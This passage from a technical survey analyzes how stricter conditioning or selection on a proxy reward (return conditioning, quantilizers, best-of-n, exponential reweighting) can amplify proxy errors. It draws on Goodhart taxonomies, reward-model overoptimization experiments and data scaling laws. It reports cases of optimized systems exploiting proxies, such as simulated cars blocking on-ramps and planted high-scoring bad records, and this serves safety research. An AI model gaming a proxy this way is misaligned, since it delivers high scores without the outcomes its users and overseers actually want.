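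Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same gap when they studied how training errors affect the result. Their guarantee for a model trained on limited data has to assume a fixed limit on how many times more often the conditioned policy visits any state than the base policy does. Conditioning alone does not ensure such a limit when luck affects which states come next.

### Removing luck from the label

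Later work mostly tried to make the label depend on what the agent did rather than on luck. Paster and colleagues proposed ESPER, which sorts the recorded runs into clusters and labels each run with the average return of its cluster. The clusters must not depend on chance events in the environment. In the casino, winning and losing runs of the large gamble would then share the label −5, and only the safe bet would have the label 2, so a user who asked for 2 would always get the safe bet. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on tasks including the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against a partly random opponent. Its returns were consistently closer to the requested ones than those of ordinary return conditioning, and its best performance was higher than that of methods that estimate values.

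Yang and colleagues object that ESPER handles random changes of state but not random rewards, and that it can blend two very different behaviours whose average returns are equal. They also give a counterexample to its supporting theorem, in which only the recorded agent's choices are random. The agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and one cluster holds the runs 00 and 11. A policy that sees only the cluster and its current position learns to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability each time. Half of its runs are then 01 or 10, which the cluster does not contain. To reproduce the cluster, the policy must also remember its first choice.

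Yang and colleagues' method conditions on a learned code that summarizes the future of a run. Earlier researchers had limited how much information such a code could contain about the future, but that limit applies equally to the agent's choices and the environment's luck, so a limit tight enough to exclude the luck also excludes most of the information about the choices. Yang and colleagues require that, once the history and the latest action are known, the code add no information about the next reward or the next state. It may still contain information about what the agent will choose to do. They prove that a policy conditioned on such a code produces runs with exactly the same probabilities as the recorded runs that have that code.

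This property matters for safety because it restores the harm limit over whole runs. To use the model, the operator draws K codes from their usual distribution and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. As in best-of-n, this makes no code more than K times as likely as before. Since each code faithfully reproduces its recorded runs, no run becomes more than K times as likely as it was under the base policy.

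The limit holds only if training succeeds perfectly, but Yang and colleagues enforce the requirement with a penalty, so a network meets it only approximately. The operator can no longer type in a desired return and must rely on a second network to predict the return of each code. Like ordinary return conditioning, the method cannot combine the good parts of different runs. It compared best with a Decision Transformer where the data were poor. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the two were about equal when 30% of the recorded moves were random. At 50%, the method was ahead at every level of slipperiness, and at 70% the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation.

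The most direct fix is to condition on an action's expected result. *ACT* (2023) argues that training on return labels imitates past achievements while ignoring randomness, and it uses advantages instead. Labeling each action with its true average result would solve the 100-armed bandit, since only the good arm averages above 0.8.

Nobody knows the true averages, so they have to be estimated. If each arm has been pulled only once, about 20 of the 99 U-shaped arms will have given a reward above 0.9. After ten pulls each, the chance that any of them still averages more than 0.9 is below 1%. But a robot almost never meets exactly the same situation ten times, so a network has to estimate averages from similar situations, and its errors become part of the label. In tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, value-based methods beat return conditioning on most datasets, but one of them was highly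 unstable on human demonstrations that covered few situations.

Amin and colleagues accept some luck in the labels they use to train their robots. During fine-tuning, they estimate the advantage of an action by adding the rewards of the next 50 steps to the network's forecast at the end of them, then subtracting its forecast at the start. Using a forecast for what happens after the 50 steps keeps out later luck, but luck within them still affects the estimate. If a cup happens to slide into place during that time, the action before it may get a positive label. In pre-training, they use the result of the whole remaining episode, which includes more luck but requires only one forecast per example. They report that this works well with large amounts of data from varied tasks. They acknowledge that their value estimator is less optimal than a more classic alternative, but they chose it because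 it was simple and highly reliable.

Even with perfect averages, the harm limit still does not hold over several decisions. In the reset example, a reset has the highest expected success at both chances, so an agent conditioned on above-average expected success always resets. It fixes the fault 75% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the agent conditioned on success. But it resets twice in 50% of jobs, 100 times the archive's rate, because it is ten times as likely to reset at each of the two decisions.

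## How a stricter condition magnifies errors in the proxy

A strict request can go wrong because of luck even when the score measures the right thing. Most scores also contain errors, and asking for a high score selects for errors that raise the score along with the true reward. To leave luck out, suppose that every action has one fixed proxy reward and one fixed true reward. The hidden cost is still the proxy reward minus the true reward, but it may now be negative, because some actions are better than their scores suggest. Whether a stricter condition helps or hurts then depends on how the errors are distributed over ordinary behaviour.

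### Selection on noise

The mildest error is random noise. Suppose that true reward and hidden cost both follow normal distributions across the base behaviour, and measure each from its own average. Write a for the variance of true reward, b for the variance of hidden cost and c for their covariance. Among actions with proxy reward m:

average true reward = m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

This fraction of each extra unit of proxy reward is real. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) derive the same fraction for the condition "proxy above m" when m is large.

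If true reward and hidden cost are independent and vary equally, half of the apparent gain is false however strict the condition is. With variances of 1, the top 10% of behaviour by proxy reward has an average proxy reward of 2.48 and an average true reward of 1.24. For the top 1%, the averages are 3.77 and 1.88, so true reward still rises as the condition gets stricter.

The correlation between proxy and true reward falls from 0.71 across all behaviour to 0.38 in the top 10% and 0.30 in the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that it goes to zero as the condition tightens, but they call this case "benign" because the true reward still increases without limit. A falling correlation among the best-scoring actions is therefore a poor sign that a stricter condition is harming the true reward.

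*Embedded Agency* recommends "just use Bayes" for this kind of noise, which here means expecting 1.24 from the top 10% instead of 2.48. The discount corrects the forecast without changing the ranking, so a designer who faces only this kind of noise still does best with the strictest request.

### Heavy tails

The result is different if very large errors are more common. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. When a score is the sum of a true reward without a heavy tail and an error with one, an extremely high score usually comes from a very large error.

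El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze the same kind of selection that a percentile condition performs. They keep the top fraction of actions by proxy score and study how the goal changes as that fraction shrinks. Further selection becomes useless under their *weak* Goodhart's law, where the correlation between proxy and goal among the kept actions approaches zero, and harmful under the *strong* law, where that correlation turns negative.

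In one example of the strong law, the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The hidden cost is always at least 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds any larger value x is (0.1/x)³. The proxy looks excellent because its correlation with the true reward is 0.96.

| Kept fraction q | Mean proxy reward | Mean hidden cost | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
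| 10% | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 1.41 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 2.12 | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.01% | 3.79 | 3.18 | 0.61 |

The true reward peaks at about 0.92, when q is around 8%. Once the score threshold m is above 1.1, the mean true reward is m/(2m − 1), which falls towards 0.5 as m increases. The strictest request produces behaviour that scores very well but is no better than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why the correlation can turn negative. When the error follows a power law, as it does here, errors above a given value exceed it by an average amount proportional to that value, in this case half of it. At a threshold of 2, an action worth 0.9 needs an error of at least 1.1 to pass, and if it passes, its score exceeds the threshold by 0.55 on average. An action worth 0.1 needs an error of at least 1.9, and its score then exceeds the threshold by 0.95 on average. So among the actions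 that pass, the worse ones tend to have higher scores.

They also offer a rule of thumb for errors of this kind: it may be counterproductive to keep a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation under the base distribution. This minimum is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% for a correlation of 0.99. The rule is cautious in the example, where it would keep no less than 30%. But even a high correlation guarantees little, because it describes ordinary actions and the danger is in the tail.

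Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a pair of theorems about the condition "proxy at least t" when the error is independent of the true reward:

- If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, the average true reward returns to its base value as t grows.
- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit.

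To find out which case applies to language models, they examined the scores that two reward models (networks trained to predict human ratings) give to text. On 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores of the Starling 7B reward model looked roughly normal. A deliberate search found high-scoring strings, but these were so improbable that a model producing the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original and gain only 0.026 in score. This suggests light tails, at least for those models and that search.

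Light tails help only if the errors are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they are not. In their counterexample, true reward is standard normal, and the proxy is perfect except for mediocre actions, those worth between −1 and 1, whose errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre actions. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward tends to 0 as the required score rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better mediocre actions need smaller errors to reach a given score. Either way, the average stays bounded, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it would grow without bound.

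The result can be much worse when the proxy's error depends on the true reward and the worst actions have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case in which the average true reward falls to its minimum as the condition gets stricter. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a huge error is then stronger evidence of a very bad action. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average can fall without limit even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true reward.

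### Rare exploits

A proxy can also be accurate for nearly every action and badly wrong about one trick. Suppose the trick makes up 0.1% of base behaviour, gets the highest proxy score and has a true reward of −50, while the other actions have standard normal true rewards that the proxy measures perfectly. If only the top-scoring fraction q of behaviour is kept, the trick's share of it is 0.1%/q, which reaches 100% when q falls to 0.1%.

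| Kept fraction q | Trick's share | Mean true reward of the other actions | Mean true reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 2% | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| 2% | 5% | 2.44 | −0.18 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.70 | −2.57 |

The best value of q is about 11%, and below about 2.1% the result is worse than with no condition at all. Each halving of q doubles the damage from the trick, while the benefit from selecting well among the other actions grows much more slowly and can never exceed √(2 × ln(1/q)). As q shrinks, the damage from any exploit that gets the top score and does a fixed amount of harm per use will therefore eventually exceed the benefit. The value of q at which this happens depends on the trick's base share and the harm it does, neither of which the designer sees.

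### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures by cause. It starts from the same model of selection, in which someone keeps every state whose proxy value reaches a threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection on noise in the proxy, which happens with every inexact measure. The normal noise and the independent heavy-tailed errors above are both examples, so this kind of Goodhart is mild only if the errors have light tails.

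*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when extreme scores come from situations unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that misreads wind speeds beyond its design limit. The rare trick is another example, as is a traffic simulation in which Laidlaw and colleagues used average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but the optimized self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left the drivers behind them stuck. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic data contained hardly any warning of this. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change in behaviour can be sudden.

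*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score long answers higher, and selecting by that score then produces longer answers that are no better. Conditioning gives some protection because the predictor draws whole answers from the data and does not pad short ones, but it still favours answers that were long for no good reason.

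The protection is weaker once the system's output changes the world it acts on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users come to prefer whatever it has shown them, with a proxy that underestimated how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the recommender, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539 on the goal.

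*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party who knows the measure and has different aims. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as unlikely to be capable of this, and advises caution about extrapolating its results to models that are. For a conditioned predictor, the adversary could also be a person who supplies training data. If they plant records of bad behaviour with top scores, and these make up 0.1% of the data, the planted records determine 1% of the predictor's behaviour at q = 10% and 10% of it at q = 1%.

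### Proxies that no setting can rescue

Sometimes every action with a high score has low true reward, so no kept fraction helps. In the formula for normal noise, this happens when a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, because true reward then falls by 0.25 on average for each extra unit of proxy. The average true reward is 0 for the base distribution, −0.62 for the top 10% and −0.94 for the top 1%. Any stricter cutoff lowers it further, and the only remedy is a different proxy.

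A proxy's errors in scoring common behaviour can have the same effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) computes an example with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
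| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base distribution has an average true reward of 0.31. Under proxy A, exponential reweighting raises this to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tried. Best-of-n reaches 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as it concentrates on output e. A third method, which Wahi calls bounded conditioning, represents the effect of a prompt. It can only tilt the probabilities along one fixed direction by a limited amount, so it can't concentrate entirely on e, and it ends at 0.60. Under proxy B, however, it ends at 0.04.

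The figures also show what a quantilizer would do, although Wahi's bounded conditioning is not one. Under proxy A, keeping the top 20% gives an average true reward of 0.79, and keeping the top 4% gives 0.36. Under proxy B, keeping the top 50% gives an average of 0, and no kept fraction improves on the base distribution by more than 0.001.

Mild optimization cannot protect against proxy B's error because the error is already part of ordinary behaviour. Wahi's bounded method raises output a from 50% to 92% of outputs, and this less than twofold increase is enough to ruin the result. Proxy B scores output c slightly too low, so the 1/q guarantee applies only if c's hidden cost counts as zero. The guaranteed limit is then 1/q times the base average hidden cost, which is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

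### A guarantee based on the spread of the errors

The 1/q guarantee requires a hidden cost that is never negative. A second guarantee allows errors in both directions, if the designer can limit their standard deviation under the base distribution. Write e for an action's hidden cost, μ for its base average, σ for its standard deviation and w for the boost that conditioning gives the action. Since the boosts average 1 under the base distribution:

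(new average of e) − μ = base average of (w − 1) × (e − μ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the limit on policy improvement, the right side is at most the standard deviation of the boost times σ. The variance of the boost is the chi-squared divergence, so:

rise in average hidden cost ≤ √(chi-squared) × σ

When only the top fraction q of actions is kept, their average error can exceed the overall average by at most √(1/q − 1) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This limit is one standard deviation at q = 50%, three at 10%, about ten at 1% and about 32 at 0.1%. A tighter limit requires knowing more about the errors, because the rise reaches this one whenever the kept actions all share one error and the discarded actions all share a lower one.

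The limit can also be used to choose q. A designer who knows σ, the scores and the base average of the hidden cost can calculate a guaranteed minimum true reward for every q. In the heavy-tailed example, where σ is 0.087, this minimum is highest at a q of about 20%, where it is 0.74. The actual true reward there is 0.89, close to the best possible 0.92. At q = 1%, the average hidden cost is 0.56, compared with a limit of 1.01 from this method and 15 from the 1/q guarantee.

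For a rare exploit, the older 1/q limit is tighter than the spread-based limit. In the help desk example, the false promise makes σ 2.1. With q at 20%, the spread-based limit on the average hidden cost is 4.4, while the 1/q limit is 0.75, which is also the actual cost. So a designer who can justify both assumptions should calculate both limits and use the lower one.

This guarantee is consistent with Carey's finding that only imitation is safe when hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, because that finding assumes the designer knows a limit only on the average, where harms and benefits can cancel. If the help desk's remote repairs have a hidden harm of h, a hidden benefit of 0.4h in its stock replies keeps the average at zero, however large h is. The standard deviation is then 0.33h, so a limit on the standard deviation also limits h.

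The lower bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove is a close relative. Measure proxy and true reward in standard deviations from their base averages, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × (remainder)

The remainder has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward under the base distribution. By the same inequality, no policy can raise the remainder's average by more than √(chi-squared). Any proxy gain that the remainder cannot account for must come from true reward, and dividing that gain by r gives the bound. When the errors are independent of the true reward, the penalty restated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) equals the limit above, because σ equals the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

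For an agent that makes many decisions, the bound requires the divergence to cover both the situations the agent reaches and its choices in each. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes each decision much as the base policy would, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. The true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy, −74.8 with a chi-squared penalty on the choices alone, and −47.6 with a penalty covering both situations and choices.

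The guarantee depends on σ, the standard deviation of the proxy's error. σ is as hard to estimate from samples as the average harm, because both can depend on very rare actions. Some heavy-tailed errors have no finite standard deviation, and then the guarantee gives no bound. A bound on σ is most plausible when the score and the harm are both bounded, as they may be in a narrow task.

### Errors among the best answers

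A strict condition makes some errors in the proxy irrelevant. If the proxy misjudges bad actions but still scores them below the threshold, conditioning on the threshold gives the same result as a perfect score would. Errors can matter only if they change which actions pass.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze this effect for exponential reweighting in *Chasing the Tail*. They assume that the true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy's scores have the same distribution but are assigned to the wrong answers. The KL divergence then depends only on the strength of the reweighting, so they can compare different patterns of error at equal optimization pressure. If the proxy reverses the order of the best answers, performance can look acceptable at low KL and collapse as KL grows. If it ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly, performance approaches the optimum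 at moderate KL.

Suppose that a percentile condition uses a proxy that reverses the order of the best 10% and ranks everything else correctly. Conditioning on the top 10% gives an average true reward of 0.95, the same as with a perfect proxy. Conditioning on the top 1% gives 0.905, compared with 0.995 for a perfect proxy. If the proxy reverses only the worst 10%, conditioning on the top q gives the same average as a perfect proxy for any q up to 90%.

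So the proxy needs to be accurate near and above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy in this range by having a language model compare pairs of very good answers and turn the differences into new items on a grading checklist. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with the refined checklists. On health questions, its answers beat those of a stronger version of the model 34.4% of the time, up from 21.7% with the initial checklists.

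A designer can also use a stricter condition to look for exploits, because it makes a trick more common in the output. If a trick makes up 0.1% of base behaviour, an inspector who reads 100 ordinary samples has a 90% chance of missing it. At q = 1%, the trick makes up a tenth of the output, and the chance of missing it in 100 samples is less than one in 30,000. This works only if careful inspection can recognise the trick as bad, which at the help desk would mean finding out whether the firm ever paid the refund.

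### Goldilocks' Law

The examples so far suggest that a little selection usually helps and a lot often hurts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result of this form, called Goldilocks' Law. The setting has a finite number of policies and outcomes, and the designer judges only the outcome. The base is an even mixture of the best *uninformed* policies, which somebody could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's goal. The paper's typical example of an uninformed policy is a randomly initialized neural network. The agent knows the environment and maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward, minus its KL divergence from the base, so λ is the strength of exponential reweighting.

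The theorem assumes a positive probability that the policies in the base mixture differ in true value. Under this assumption, however few bits of information the proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a better average result than the best uninformed policy.

The first small amount of exponential reweighting changes the average true reward in proportion to the covariance of proxy and true reward under the base distribution, so mild reweighting helps when that covariance is positive. In Wahi's example, the covariance is 0.10 for proxy A, where mild reweighting helps, and −0.03 for proxy B, where reweighting hurts from the start. Marklund and colleagues need only show that some easily obtained proxy has a positive covariance with the goal.

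The law is therefore weaker than its name suggests. It does not guarantee that a given proxy has a safe setting, and it gives neither the size of the gain nor a way to find λ. Its base distribution also consists of uninformed behaviour that achieves little, whereas a predictor trained on people starts from competent behaviour, including some competent ways of doing harm.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy must carry an enormous amount of information for a highly capable agent to maximize it without catastrophe. The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. They extend it to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but still assume that rewards are independent between groups. Real goals have more structure. For example, people who dislike one kind of blackout dislike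 most others, and a proxy that exploits this structure might need far less information.

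## What experiments show as selection gets stricter

Worked examples can show that the true reward may peak and then fall as a condition tightens, but not where the peak lies for real models. Researchers have looked for the peak in several experiments, most of which varied something related to a condition on a predictor: the n in best-of-n, the strength of exponential reweighting, or a guidance weight. The closest test of conditioning itself is an old experiment by Carey, whose models learned only from the best-scoring fraction of recorded behaviour.

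### A large reward model in place of human judges

Measuring the true reward directly takes many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then used best-of-n or reinforcement learning to get answers with high proxy scores from a GPT-3 model, and tracked the gold scores of those answers.

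With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed this curve:

gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain starts out proportional to d, and the second term later pulls it down. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with ln d in place of the last d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted the gold scores when they went up to n = 60,000.

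In the formula, the average gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If best-of-50 is the best setting, a designer who uses best-of-2,000 instead loses only a quarter of the gain, and the gain doesn't reach zero until about n = 340,000. But the largest factor by which selection can raise the probability of a rare, harmful answer goes from 50 to 2,000. A gentle decline in the average is therefore a poor guide to how much protection against rare harm is left.

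The position of the peak depended mostly on the proxy scorer. Proxies with more parameters or more training comparisons reached higher gold scores and declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, but if the result holds more generally, a designer can keep the same selection setting after upgrading the predictor and has to find a new one only after changing the scorer.

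However, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. So we can't find a safe setting for a conditioned predictor just by matching its KL divergence to a point on the best-of-n curve.

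The gold model also makes mistakes. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the proxy picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred draws, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked a definition of a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want. It measures how a small model's errors grow relative to a larger model of the same family, and the two may well share some errors.

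The decline also appears in training methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model whose score could be exploited. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The curve for reinforcement learning fit these win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. A return-conditioned model also has no separate scorer at run time, but that is no reason to expect it to avoid the decline.

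### How much data a strict request needs

If the scorer determines where the peak lies, a designer would like to know how strict a request can be for a given amount of rating data. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one and tests it with larger models.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 answers to each. The gold model judged these answers in 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, increasing the number by adding whole prompts. They tested each proxy using best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts with 8,192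 answers each.

Each proxy's peak gain, meaning its highest average gold gain at any n, grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a formula in √M and 57.1% for one in M. The fit was about as good with exponential reweighting in place of best-of-n. With noise that changed a third of the labels, the formula still accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation in the two smaller proxies.

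The experiments barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which accounted for 99.0% in the same test and did slightly better on the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Over this range ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the two curves have nearly the same shape. The tests with larger proxies and clean labels favour the square root. Growth is very slow either way, since multiplying the data by 500 multiplies ln M by only 2 and √(ln M) by only 1.4.

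The formula comes from a simple model. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence from the base distribution is at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most:

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The first limit, K, is the one Mroueh proved for scores with light tails. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and they give no information about the rest. Selection based on M comparisons can therefore do no better than a perfect judge choosing among roughly 2pM answers. The best of N normal draws averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

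Aouad and colleagues also show that a designer can get close to this limit by taking about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair and ranking them. When the KL budget is large enough, this gives a gain of about σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))). The square root inside the logarithm halves it, so the gain and the limit differ by a factor of at most about √2. They recommend letting the KL budget grow like ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

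For a quantilizer without ties, the KL divergence is ln(1/q), so the advice is to shrink q in proportion to 1/(pM). The limit applies to any procedure that learns about true reward only from the comparisons, including a predictor trained on labels from the resulting proxy. But it doesn't give a usable figure for q. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the useful q lies between 1 in 775 (from the ranking method) and 1 in 600,000 (from the upper limit). If p is 1%, it lies between about 1 in 8 and 1 in 6,000. Nobody has measured p, and Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylized quantity.

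Following the rule also weakens the guarantee against hidden harm. Suppose a designer with p = 1 collects 100 times as many comparisons, going from 3,000 to 300,000, and reduces q by the same factor. The upper limit on the gain rises by about 24%, from 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations, while the 1/q limit on hidden harm becomes 100 times looser. Choosing q to maximize the true reward that the 1/q limit guarantees gives a much larger q. If scores follow a normal distribution and the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour is 0.01 standard deviations, the best q is about 2.6%, however much data the scorer has seen. The data rule is therefore best read as a limit beyond which extra strictness is pointless, and a designer worried about rare harm has reason to stop long before it.

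There are three further reasons for caution:

- The experiments tested how high the peak is, not where it is. The KL budget of about ln(pM) comes from the theory alone.
- Aouad and colleagues picked the best n for each proxy after seeing the gold scores, which a designer in the field does not have.
- In their model, the best possible proxy never makes the true reward fall. Its score for an answer is the average true reward given the comparisons, so selecting harder can stop helping but can't hurt. The model therefore has no place for the rare exploit that scores at the very top.

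The real gold scores were not exactly normal either. On all four prompts examined closely, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The formula still fitted, so the slow growth does not seem to depend on the exact shape of the distribution. The formula has not yet been tested with human preferences or with a retrained model.

### Four shapes of curve

As selection gets stricter, the true reward can follow other patterns besides a rise and then a fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) classifies the possible patterns. It ranks answers by proxy score from the 0th to the 100th percentile, then looks at how the true reward changes at the two ends.

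| True reward at the bottom of the ranking | True reward at the top of the ranking | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Steady improvement |
| Rising | Falling | Improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") |
| Falling | Rising | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| Falling | Falling | Immediate decline |

The table shows that the rise and fall is not inevitable, although the abstract says it is for a broad class of methods and the survey by Wang and colleagues repeats this. In a simple counterexample from Wahi, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy is always wrong but ranks every answer correctly, so stricter selection never hurts.

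The theorem behind the table is also too strong. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve changes direction at most once for any true reward that has finite limits. A counterexample is a true reward of 1 for answers between the 40th and 90th percentiles of proxy score, 1 again between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is then 0.51 with no selection, 0.69 for best-of-3, 0.27 for best-of-25, 0.70 for best-of-250 and 0.01 for best-of-5,000, so the curve has two peaks. The proof fails because it treats a function that changes with n as if it were fixed. The classification holds if the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, and it then covers quantilizers too.

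This can mislead anyone who searches for the best setting by trying a few values. In the example, a designer who went from best-of-3 to best-of-25 would conclude that selection had gone too far and would miss a second peak. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and assume that steady improvement over every setting tried so far rules out a fall at the next one.

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for picking the setting, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The designer collects this sample once, for example by paying for ratings from a much more expensive model. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the n beyond which the average true reward stops rising. For a quantilizer, the equivalent rule is to keep raising the threshold as long as answers at the threshold have a lower true reward than the average of those above it.

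Best-of-n and quantilizers perform differently when a designer misses the right setting. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, the true reward rises along the proxy ranking to a maximum of 1 at about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the very top. The results below come from applying their formula to best-of-n and averaging the same curve over the top fraction for a quantilizer.

| Largest boost (n or 1/q) | Mean true reward, best-of-n | Mean true reward, quantilizer |
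|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The quantilizer does better than best-of-n up to the peak and worse after it. Best-of-n selects less strongly, so its results depend less on whether the top answers are good or bad. A conditioned predictor that follows its condition closely would behave like the quantilizer, so a request that is too strict would hurt its results more than those of best-of-n.

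Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune in two settings. In the first, a small Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They used a reward model's scores as the true reward and built a proxy that agreed with them except among the top answers, which it ranked in reverse. They then applied best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, the average true reward eventually fell as n grew. They also tried a softer version that picks one of the n answers at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. With its strength tuned by HedgeTune, this version did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

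The second setting used proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and left the scores unaltered. The rise and fall appeared in some runs, and tuning found the peak in those runs. When the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, not selecting worked best.

So a designer who has true scores for a sample can find the right setting by measurement, although the sample will usually miss very rare tricks.

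### Guidance weight in image models

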